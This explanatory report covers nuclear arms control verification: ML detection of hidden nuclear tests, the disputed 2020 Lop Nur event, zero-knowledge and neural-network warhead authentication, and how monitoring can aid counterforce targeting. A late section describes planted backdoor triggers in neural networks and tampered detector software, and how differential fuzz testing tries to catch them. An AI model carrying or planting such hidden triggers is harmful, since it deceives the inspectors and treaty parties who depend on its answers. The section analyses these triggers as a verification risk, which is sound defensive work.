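Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have responded publicly to the proposal, and they have hardly discussed the limits it would verify. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal in February to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. On 20 October, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent talks and said that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Xi Jinping proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism, as Kang reports, but neither would limit weapons.

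In *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, Rodgers and Horschig (2026) argue that treaties that reduce the number of weapons are gone and unlikely to return. They propose instead to ban nuclear weapons in space, make nuclear testing more transparent and forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons. If they are right, satellites will have no new limits on the number of weapons to verify.

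Even with better software, governments would also still have a reason to refuse monitoring. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), the details that prove a country is keeping an agreement can also expose its weapons to attack. France announced in March 2026 that it would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which suggests that some governments now value secrecy more than reassuring other countries.

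A country that wants to reassure others could do so without a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a UNIDIR study, describes how a country could show that some of its silos are empty. The government would first publish a list of the silos it claims are empty, coded so that others couldn't read it and the government couldn't change it later. A public random number generator would then select one silo from the list, and the government would open it for any satellite to photograph.

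Suppose that a government claims 50 empty silos but has hidden missiles in 10 of them. If it had to open one randomly chosen silo each month, the chance of selecting a loaded one within a year would be

1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup> = 0.93.

The government could refuse to open that silo, but everyone would see the refusal. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment to test the method. The experiment would need only one willing government and a few silos.

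## Can machine learning detect a hidden nuclear test?

Countries test nuclear weapons partly to develop new designs, so a ban on testing can slow an arms race even when no treaty limits the number of weapons. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion and has 187 signatories, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Machine learning helps analysts find weak signals that older software misses, but it is much less able to show what caused them.

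### The monitoring network

In February 2026, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were certified, according to the CTBTO (2026). Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground and are the main way to detect underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air that are too low in frequency for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect air samples and measure their radioactivity, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

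In an earlier statement, of 6 February 2026, the CTBTO put the smallest test that the network can detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. For an explosion in hard rock, seismologists often estimate the magnitude as

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. A 500-tonne test would have a magnitude of about 4.2, and a 10-tonne test just under 3. The world has more than 100,000 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 3 and 4, so a search for smaller tests must reject many more harmless events.

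An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, or P waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves, or S waves, that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore measure the ratio of P to S waves, and a high ratio suggests an explosion. But an earthquake sends out more P waves in some directions than in others, so a single station may record a high ratio by chance.

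Larger events are easier to identify because more stations record them clearly. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves were more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

### Finding arrivals and grouping them

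Conventional software first looks for the moment a wave reaches a station by dividing the average vibration over a short recent period by the average over a longer one. It reports an arrival when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A second program, called Global Association, groups arrivals at different stations that could have come from the same event. Analysts then check the resulting list and add events it missed. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin start from the automatic list.

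Neural networks can find arrivals more reliably because they learn the shape of the waves as well as their strength. Weiqiang Zhu and Gregory Beroza described PhaseNet, a network trained on recordings in which analysts had marked the arrivals, in *Geophysical Journal International* in 2019. On about 78,000 test recordings from northern California, it found 86% of P waves and 76% of S waves to within a tenth of a second, compared with 56% and 14% for a conventional program. The recordings were mostly of nearby earthquakes in one well-studied region, so the figures may not hold for a station hundreds of kilometres from a nuclear test in Central Asia.

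The CTBTO's NET-VISA software improves the next step, grouping the arrivals. Its model contains estimates of how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, and how often each station reports an arrival that belongs to no event. The program proposes possible events, moves or removes them, and searches for the set that best explains all the reports. In simplified form, the odds that a proposed event is real are

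prior odds × Π<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(record at station *k* | event) / *P*(record at station *k* | no event).

Suppose the prior odds of an event are 1 to 1,000. Two stations report arrivals at the expected times, and each report is 50 times as likely if the event happened. A third station reports nothing, which is 0.4 times as likely if the event happened, because the station should probably have detected it. The odds are then 50 × 50 × 0.4 / 1,000 = 1, or even. If the third station had also reported an arrival, the odds would be 125 to 1. Global Association uses rules of thumb instead of a probability model like this one.

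*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA misses 60% fewer events than the older program, Global Association. According to a CTBTO conference abstract, extensive tests with experts from member states also found substantially fewer misses. The two programs now run in parallel, and analysts use NET-VISA's results to improve their bulletin.

These evaluations mostly show how well the software finds earthquakes. The prior odds could make a secret nuclear test harder to detect, since an event in a place with few past earthquakes needs stronger evidence.

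Another method, waveform cross-correlation, searches for signals that closely match a known event. Kitov reports that it can lower the detection threshold tenfold, and that in earlier experiments it added 50 to 70% more events to the analysts' bulletin. It may detect explosions of a few tonnes at a known test site, according to a report cited in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). But the method needs a recorded event from nearby, so it can't find the first explosion at a new, seismically quiet site.

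### Too few explosions to learn from

Once software has found an event, a classifier can estimate whether it was an explosion. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, most of them at a handful of sites and before modern digital recording. Only North Korea has openly tested this century, always at the same site. A network trained on such data might learn to recognise the rock around a test site instead of the explosion.

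Louisa Barama and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish nuclear explosions, earthquakes and noise from P waves alone. In *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2023, they reported that it correctly identified over 95% of the signals in its validation set. They also tested it on North Korean explosions left out of the training data and called the results promising. In the same journal in 2022, Qingkai Kong and colleagues combined a neural network with physical measurements such as the P-to-S ratio. The combination worked better in new regions than a network alone, so, as in climate models, some built-in physics helps with unfamiliar data.

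The known tests are also much larger than the ones a country might try to hide. The ten documented at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so even the weakest of these tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event would.

A country can weaken the signal further by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Researchers have few recordings of decoupled nuclear explosions, so they substitute chemical ones. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion with radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled tests (Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*).

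Earthquakes can hide explosions too. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2025 that a detector's success rate for buried 1.7-tonne explosions fell from 97% to 37% when the signals overlapped with those of an earthquake. North Korea's tests have made the area around its test site more seismically active. Chinese seismologists counted 1,399 tremors there between 2008 and 2025, according to ČT24's *Severokorejské jaderné testy probudily spící seismologické zlomy*. A tester could not predict an isolated earthquake, but could wait for one large enough to cause many aftershocks and test during them.

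### Xenon from bombs, reactors and hospitals' suppliers

Radioactive xenon can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because the gas can seep out through cracks in the rock. But nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too. Analysts distinguish these sources by comparing four forms, xenon-131m, 133, 133m and 135, which decay at different speeds. A bomb produces its xenon almost instantly. In a reactor that runs for months, the long-lived forms accumulate while the short-lived ones decay. Isotope factories irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their xenon can look more like a bomb's.

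Time removes much of the difference. Half of any xenon-135 decays in about 9 hours, compared with just over 5 days for xenon-133. After *t* hours, their ratio is

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × 2<sup>−*t*(1/9.1 − 1/126)</sup>.

After two days it has fallen to about one-thirtieth of its starting value. Some xenon escapes only much later. A station in Takasaki, Japan, detected xenon from North Korea's February 2013 test 55 days after the explosion, when only the two longest-lived forms were still measurable.

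A classifier can help detect a hidden test by using the amounts of four radioactive xenon isotopes together with the normal levels at each station. But there are hardly any xenon measurements from real tests, so researchers have to add simulated xenon releases from explosions to real background measurements. The classifier therefore depends on assumptions about how much gas escapes and when, and it cannot help if no gas reaches a station.

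### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had used decoupling to conceal its testing. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

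The public evidence is mainly a weak signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's magnitude as 2.75 and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, found the strong P waves typical of an explosion, but an earthquake can produce the same pattern. Because NORSAR also had good data from only one station, it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. The CTBTO identified two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

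The German foreign policy institute SWP is more inclined to believe that a test took place. Its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) suggests that the second event was the collapse of the cavity left by the explosion. However, the CTBTO's estimated locations for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, much too far for a collapsing cavity. Such estimates can be badly wrong for events this weak, so the distance doesn't rule out SWP's explanation, but it removes much of the support for it.

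SWP also argues that the yield could have been 200 to 400 tonnes of TNT, which it considers too large for a permitted experiment. The State Department estimates that the signal corresponds to 10 tonnes, and decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. In a long tunnel the factor may be only 5 to 10, according to Kitov, which would give 50 to 100 tonnes. Both figures depend on the assumption that there was a decoupled explosion, so they are not evidence that one took place.

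Kitov searched three days of CTBTO data for weak events that the normal process had missed. His program used 76 known events from the region as templates and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the same part of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst had checked them, and Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test. Sensitive software can complicate such a dispute by finding more events that need an explanation.

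Satellite images were also inconclusive. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day but notes that American intelligence agencies have many more sources. A visit to the site might help, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Disagreement over the number of inspections had helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963. In September 2026 the American government was still raising the suspected tests with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

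### Measuring tests too small to detect from afar

Some experiments release less energy than a kilogram of TNT, far too little for the CTBTO's network to detect. The United States interprets the treaty as allowing experiments in which plutonium is compressed but no self-sustaining chain reaction begins, and other nuclear powers largely accept this. If *N* is the number of neutrons in the plutonium, then

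d*N*/d*t* = α*N*.

An experiment is allowed if α stays below zero and forbidden if it rises above zero, even for a moment.

de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, propose to measure what remains after such an experiment. Scientists usually carry these out inside a steel vessel, which keeps the radioactive debris. The debris emits gamma rays at energies that identify each substance. The team compares the gamma rays from fission products with those from the remaining plutonium. Each ratio is approximately

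*R* = *cSD*(*r* + *kY*/*m*),

where *c* and *k* are known constants, *S* is the effect of shielding, and *D* is the effect of radioactive decay since the test. *r* stands for fission products already present before the test, *Y* for the yield, and *m* for the mass of plutonium. Inspectors may not know most of these values, and a single ratio cannot distinguish a doubled yield from a halved mass.

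The team simulated 66 million gamma spectra, varying the yield, the amount of plutonium, its shape before the test, the thickness of the vessel and the timing and length of the measurement. It then trained six kinds of model on 82 ratios from each spectrum. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees and fits each one to the errors of those before it, performed best, and a neural network did slightly worse.

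With a limit of 1 kilogram of TNT, XGBoost correctly classified more than 95% of tests whose yields were within 100 grams of the limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms, it misclassified 2% of 13-kilogram tests as under the limit and 13% of 9-kilogram tests as over it. A second version estimated the yield itself, with an average error of 12.4%.

These figures come entirely from simulations. The test cases used the same few vessel thicknesses and plutonium masses as the training data, so real debris could be considerably harder to classify. Models trained on a narrow range of conditions did poorly outside it, so the team recommends training on a wide range.

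Even an accurate yield would not always show whether a country had broken the rule, because the gamma rays do not directly reveal α. Only a self-sustaining reaction can produce more than a few tens of grams, so a yield of 1 kilogram would show a violation, but a yield of 1 gram could come from a test that broke the rule or one that did not. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a limit on yield would be easier to verify. During the treaty negotiations, the United States proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain proposed 45 kilograms. The team is fairly confident that a limit of about 1 gram would stop inexperienced countries from using such tests to design new warheads, but less sure that it would restrain the established nuclear powers.

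The host state would have to declare the experiment, preserve the vessel and its debris, and admit inspectors within about a year. In the simulations, the detector stood 20 centimetres from the vessel for up to 24 hours. The host could help by disclosing the plutonium mass and the date of the test, though a false value would make the result worse. If the host wanted to keep the exact yield secret, the inspectors could use the model that outputs only whether the test exceeded the limit. These inspections would not reveal an undeclared experiment in another tunnel.

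Governments have so far been reluctant to allow even simpler visits. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined.

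## Can an algorithm confirm a warhead without revealing its design?

New START inspectors used radiation detectors mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or required countries to dismantle some, would need inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Otherwise, a country could hand over fakes for dismantling and keep the real warheads.

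A measurement detailed enough to expose a good fake would also show how a real warhead is built. The country that owns the warhead, called the host, does not want a rival to learn the design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that no country has yet tried to verify that another has dismantled warheads under an arms control agreement between them.

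### Attributes, templates and information barriers

*Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) reviews the two main ways researchers have developed to check a warhead. In the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few properties that every warhead should have, such as containing more than a certain amount of plutonium, and an instrument checks each one. Inspectors need no real warhead for comparison, but any object with the right properties will pass. The instrument may also give the wrong amount of plutonium if other materials in the object absorb some of the radiation. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) assesses how well instruments work when inspectors do not fully know how the object is arranged.

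In the template approach, the instrument records the radiation from one trusted warhead and compares other objects with that record. A simple comparison is

χ² = Σ (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub>)² / σ<sub>i</sub>²,

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is a reading from the object, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the same reading from the trusted warhead, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the normal random difference between them. With 16 readings, a genuine warhead should score about 16, and a limit of 32 would wrongly reject about 1% of genuine ones. A fake that shifted four of the readings by five times the normal difference would score about 116.

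*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system called TRIS that uses only sixteen numbers to confirm a warhead. The Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles American warheads, has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in closed containers.

A template is reliable only if it was made from a real warhead. Inspectors could take that warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on missiles that carry fakes.

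Both approaches collect secret data, so designers add an information barrier, a device or procedure that lets an inspector see a test's result but not the underlying measurements. A typical barrier is a sealed computer that shows only a green or a red light. The host may fear that the computer secretly stores the data, while the inspectors may fear that it shows green for everything. Neither side can check by looking inside, because a modern chip contains millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser have suggested using processors from the early days of home computing, whose parts are large enough to examine, though someone would still have to check the software.

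### A picture that comes out blank

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without recording the secret data. Their *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The method uses bubble detectors, tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn the droplet into a visible bubble, so people can count neutrons without electronics. An inspection would go broadly as follows:

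1. The two sides agree on a number *N*, the bubbles that each detector should contain at the end.
2. In private, the host preloads the detectors by exposing them to neutrons. If a detector behind a real warhead would gain *w* bubbles, the host gives it *N* − *w* in advance.
3. The host presents the trusted warhead, the object to be checked and a preloaded set of detectors for each. The inspectors choose at random which set goes with which object.
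4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds *x* bubbles to each detector behind it.
5. Both sides count the bubbles.

The final count in a detector is

(*N* − *w*) + *x* = *N* + (*x* − *w*).

Suppose *N* is 1,200 and a real warhead would add 700 bubbles to a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 500. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,200 there and in every other detector, so the picture is blank. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 840 and bring the total to 1,340, far outside the random variation of about 35. The random variation reveals nothing about the design either, because it is the same as if the beam had met no object, so the inspectors could have produced the same blank picture themselves.

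A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to match the fake. That works only if the inspectors happen to pair this set with the fake, which they do half the time. If the host must prepare new sets for each round and the inspectors choose again, the chance of passing ten rounds is

(1/2)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%.

Real measurements are less clear-cut, because a wrong pairing can pass by luck. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that a cheating host passes a round with a probability of at most

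1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of objects, including the trusted warhead, and β is the chance that a wrong pairing passes. With two objects and a β of 10%, this is 55%, and the chance of passing ten rounds is about 0.25%. Genuine warheads can also fail by bad luck. If one passes each round 95% of the time, it will pass all ten only 60% of the time, so the two sides would need a rule that combines the rounds instead of rejecting an object after a single failure.

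Philippe and colleagues, who included two of the protocol's three inventors, tested the blank picture in a laboratory with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They placed seven detectors behind each arrangement and added up ten exposures. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, within the range expected from chance. The test clearly detected three fakes: one with the arrangement reversed, one with a steel block added and one with a steel block removed. In a fourth fake, an aluminium block replaced a steel one, and a deviation at least as large as the one measured would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. A rule that rejected only results with a probability below 1% would have passed this fake. The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

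### Objections from Sandia

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the protocol soon after its publication, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They praise the inspectors' last-minute choice, which could also be useful with other instruments. Their main objection is that the protocol shows only that objects are alike. If the host presented only identical empty containers, all of them would pass. At least one object must be a warhead that the inspectors already trust, and someone must guard it between inspections and bring it to each inspection.

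They also point out that cryptographers make up for errors by repeating the test, but repetition is slow in arms control. Each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so more than a few dozen per warhead would hardly be possible.

A failed test can also reveal secrets. If the neutron beam did not start, the detectors would show only the preload, from which anyone could calculate a picture of the warhead. A slightly misplaced warhead would reveal some of its edges, and what these small errors reveal could add up over many inspections. Inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trusted it, but that rejection would also expose part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that nobody knows where each detector stood, but they are not sure even this would hide everything.

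Digital zero-knowledge proofs can help with a different task, tracking the warheads a country has declared. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that checks whether records of these warheads comply with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. But a record cannot show that the object it refers to is a real warhead.

### A neural network and a scrambling screen

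In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing the trusted warhead with a neural network. They argue that inspectors cannot be sure a trusted warhead is real, and that using one could leak secrets.

In this scheme, a neutron source splits some of the uranium in the object, which releases more neutrons. These pass through a plastic screen with 400 holes to an array of bubble detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with plastic rods, in a random pattern that the inspectors do not know. The rods deflect the neutrons and scramble the picture. The network receives the bubble counts and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

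Lyu and colleagues trained the network entirely on simulations. The simulated genuine warheads were based on several designs, including a simplified one that other physicists had published. To simulate fakes, the team removed some of the uranium, lowered its enrichment or replaced it with lead. They also tested the network on loose pieces of uranium. They report that the network could distinguish sufficient from insufficient nuclear material across these cases. But the paper gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of test cases, so readers can't assess its claim of good accuracy.

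Lyu and colleagues also count loose uranium of the right amount and enrichment as a "real warhead", and they treat the network's acceptance of this uranium as proof that it ignores the secret design. A country could therefore hand over loose uranium and keep its warheads. The scheme is an attribute test, which could help to account for nuclear material but cannot confirm a warhead.

Nobody has reported testing the scheme with a physical object, with plutonium, or against people trying to fool it. It also may not keep the design secret. The screen removes the object's visible round outline from the detector readings, but a computer might still recover it. If inspectors kept the readings from many rounds, each with a different random pattern, averaging them might cancel out the patterns and reveal the outline. The blank picture in the 2014 protocol does not have this weakness, as long as the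 objects match and the host preloads the detectors accurately.

Training the network creates a further problem. The two sides would run the simulations together, using data that the host declares. If the data described the real warhead, the inspectors could learn its secrets. If they described a simplified public design instead, the real warhead might differ too much from the training data for the network's answer to be reliable.

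### Five hundred simple parts

Kowitt and colleagues keep the trusted warhead but use physics and simple electronics instead of software. A generator sends out short pulses of neutrons, and those with less energy take longer to reach a detector two metres away. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so it leaves gaps at particular arrival times. A full record of arrival times would reveal too much, so the circuit counts neutrons only in two short intervals agreed on by both sides. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons that would arrive in one interval, and the other serves for comparison.

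The inspectors see only the two counts and the measuring times, from which they calculate

*r* = count rate in the first interval / count rate in the second.

More uranium-235 gives a lower ratio. The host places a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam to stop inspectors from working out how much there is. The same foil stays in place when the trusted warhead and the inspected object are measured, so the two ratios should match if the objects match.

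In the test, a plate of highly enriched uranium stood in for the warhead and a plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, for the fake. The ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, with uncertainties of about 0.008 and 0.016. The difference, measured in units of its own uncertainty, was

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6.

Such a difference would occur by chance about once in a billion tests. Two measurements of the enriched plate, taken on different days, agreed.

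The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 carry the raw signal from the detector. This makes the circuit much easier to check than a computer chip, though Kowitt and colleagues accept that someone could still substitute a doctored part. They have not worked out a procedure for certifying the equipment.

The test was also easy, because the two plates differed about as much as uranium samples can. The team has not tried plutonium, realistic shapes or a fake with the right material in the wrong arrangement. The neutron generator's output varied by more than 15% on some days, and the main result uses only the two days without this problem.

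### Hidden flaws and planted triggers

A neural network can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. The fakes in the Chinese training data have too little uranium-235 or none. The network may have learned to recognise only those kinds of fake, and a host would try to build a different kind. Since both sides would hold a copy of the finished network, the host could test simulated fakes on its own computers until one passed.

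Someone could also plant a trigger, a hidden instruction that makes the system give a false answer only under certain conditions. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, studied this danger in the ordinary software of a radiation detector. Before giving the instrument to the host, inspectors record how it responds to a weak radioactive source under 100 random settings, which they keep secret. When the host returns it, they repeat the measurements and look for differences.

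The team hid code in the instrument that falsified the data only during the hour of the inspection. The random settings included the clock time, and 38 of the 100 repeated measurements raised an alarm. A second piece of hidden code, which responded to the number of gamma rays, led to 70 alarms. Without hidden code, the instrument raised no alarms in the first experiment and at least one false alarm in the second.

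Random testing works only if it happens to set off the trigger. If a share *q* of the possible settings does so, the chance that *n* tests find it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The first trigger covered one of the three hours that the team tested, so 100 tests were almost certain to find it. If only one setting in a million sets off a trigger, 100 tests have a 0.01% chance of finding it. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss code triggered only by weapons-grade material, because they tested with radioactive caesium.

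Triggers in neural networks can be even harder to find, because they need no separate piece of code. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network that recognised road signs normally but misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Training the network together, as Lyu and colleagues propose, makes it harder for either side to plant a trigger, but each must still trust the data and software that the other brings.

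Inspecting the network's weights would not settle a dispute either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that methods for explaining neural networks are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

### Would a simpler rule do?

A simple rule is easier to trust because officials from both countries can repeat the calculation by hand and work out in advance which fakes would pass. Vavrek and colleagues considered using machine learning to compare their measurements but noted that a basic statistical test "may be easier to negotiate into a treaty".

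Governments have already agreed on such rules. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a simple neutron measurement. This was easier than confirming a warhead because inspectors only had to distinguish two known types.

A learned classifier could in principle accept many warhead designs without a trusted example of each, which would remove the most serious practical obstacle to the template approach. The Chinese scheme avoids needing a trusted warhead only by checking whether an object contains enough nuclear material, and a simple rule might do that as well. Lyu and colleagues report that the fakes released noticeably fewer neutrons, and the same share of the holes in their screen is always filled. Counting all the bubbles and rejecting any object below an agreed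 total might therefore catch most of the same fakes. The paper does not compare the network with such a rule, so it gives no reason to prefer the network.

Machine learning may be more useful before an inspection than during one. Each side could use it to search simulated fake warheads for any that would pass under the agreed rule, and the sides could then negotiate a better rule. The inspectors would not have to trust the search program, because they could check each fake it found with an ordinary simulation.

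## When does better monitoring make nuclear war more likely?

Satellite images that show how many missile launchers a country has also show where they are. An inspector needs only the number, but a military planner could use the locations to attack. Strategists use the word counterforce for attacks meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

Nuclear powers deter each other by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker. This ability is called a secure second strike. Several countries hide missiles on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, calls a nuclear relationship stable when neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis or to expand its arsenal. Better monitoring can strengthen or weaken both conditions. The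 Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the assumption that more openness automatically brings more security.

### From counting to targeting

Counting weapons by satellite has calmed fears before. In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union made its bomber force look larger by flying the same aircraft past twice at an air show. By June 1964 American satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet long-range missile complexes, according to Igor Morić's lecture slides for ICTP. A 1968 intelligence report stated without qualification that no new complexes had appeared in the past year.

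Those complexes stayed in one place. A mobile launcher keeps driving after the satellite has passed, so the attacker must destroy the whole area it could have reached. If one warhead disables any launcher within *r* kilometres, the attacker needs at least

*N* = ((*vt* + ε) / *r*)²

warheads. Here *v* is the launcher's speed, *t* is the time from the image to the explosion, and ε is the error in the reported position. The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, a radius of 5 kilometres, no position error and a missile flight of 30 minutes.

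| Last known position | Warheads needed for one launcher |
|---|---|
| Parked at its base, and still there | 1 |
| On patrol, live image | 16 |
| On patrol, image 1 hour old | 144 |
| On patrol, image 2 hours old | 400 |
| On patrol, image 6 hours old | 2,704 |

An image every six hours can be good enough for counting launchers but almost useless for attacking them on patrol. According to Morić's slides, the average gap between commercial images of the northern hemisphere at five-metre resolution is under six hours for optical satellites and under two hours for radar. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation argues that pessimists have overlooked much shorter gaps, of tens of minutes, in which a launcher can move tens of kilometres.

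The table overstates the attacker's problem, because launchers mostly keep to roads. Software with data on the road network and a unit's habits could rule out most of the circle.

For finding submarines, a precise location matters more than a recent one. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour travels only 4.5 kilometres in half an hour, but if a faint sound locates it only to within 50 kilometres, that leaves about 7,900 square kilometres of sea to search.

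Morić and Korda propose displaying launchers at their bases. Rivals already know where the main bases are, so this adds less danger than tracking launchers on patrol would, as long as the launchers can leave again quickly.

The danger also depends on who receives the data and how soon. If a treaty body released its images a day late, they could still be used to count weapons, but the positions they showed would be out of date. No government can impose such a delay on a rival's own satellites, whose images can go to the rival's treaty analysts and missile crews at the same time.

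### Why a vulnerable state might act early

A government that thinks a rival is tracking its launchers may move them out of their bases to protect them. The rival will see them leave and may conclude that an attack is coming. The government may also raise its alert level or give more officers the authority to launch, which increases the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

The most dangerous response is to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. Suppose that a warning has a probability *q* of being real. Let *B* be what the country loses by waiting if the attack is real, and *C* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once seems better only if

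*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If most of the weapons would survive, *B* is small and a leader loses little by waiting. If *C* is 99 times as large as *B*, she would need to be 99% sure. If the rival's tracking makes *B* ten times larger, the threshold falls to 91%. No leader would calculate like this in a crisis, but the formula shows why vulnerable weapons make false alarms more dangerous.

Governments have reasons for such fears. In 2006 a US Air Force study published by Air University recommended persistent surveillance of mobile missiles and military planning for pre-emption as well as deterrence. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian strategic bombers at their bases. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites estimates that up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers were damaged or destroyed, though American officials gave much lower numbers at the time. The bombers were parked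 in the open at known airfields, so the attack is weak evidence about the vulnerability of launchers on patrol. CSIS argues that China still worries about the survival of its forces, even as it builds 350 new missile silos. If so, better tracking may already be contributing to an arms race.

### Could AI find every launcher and submarine?

*The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) claimed that computer vision, large data sets and drones were making the hunt for mobile missiles faster, cheaper and better. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *International Security* in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making arsenals easier to destroy. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible.

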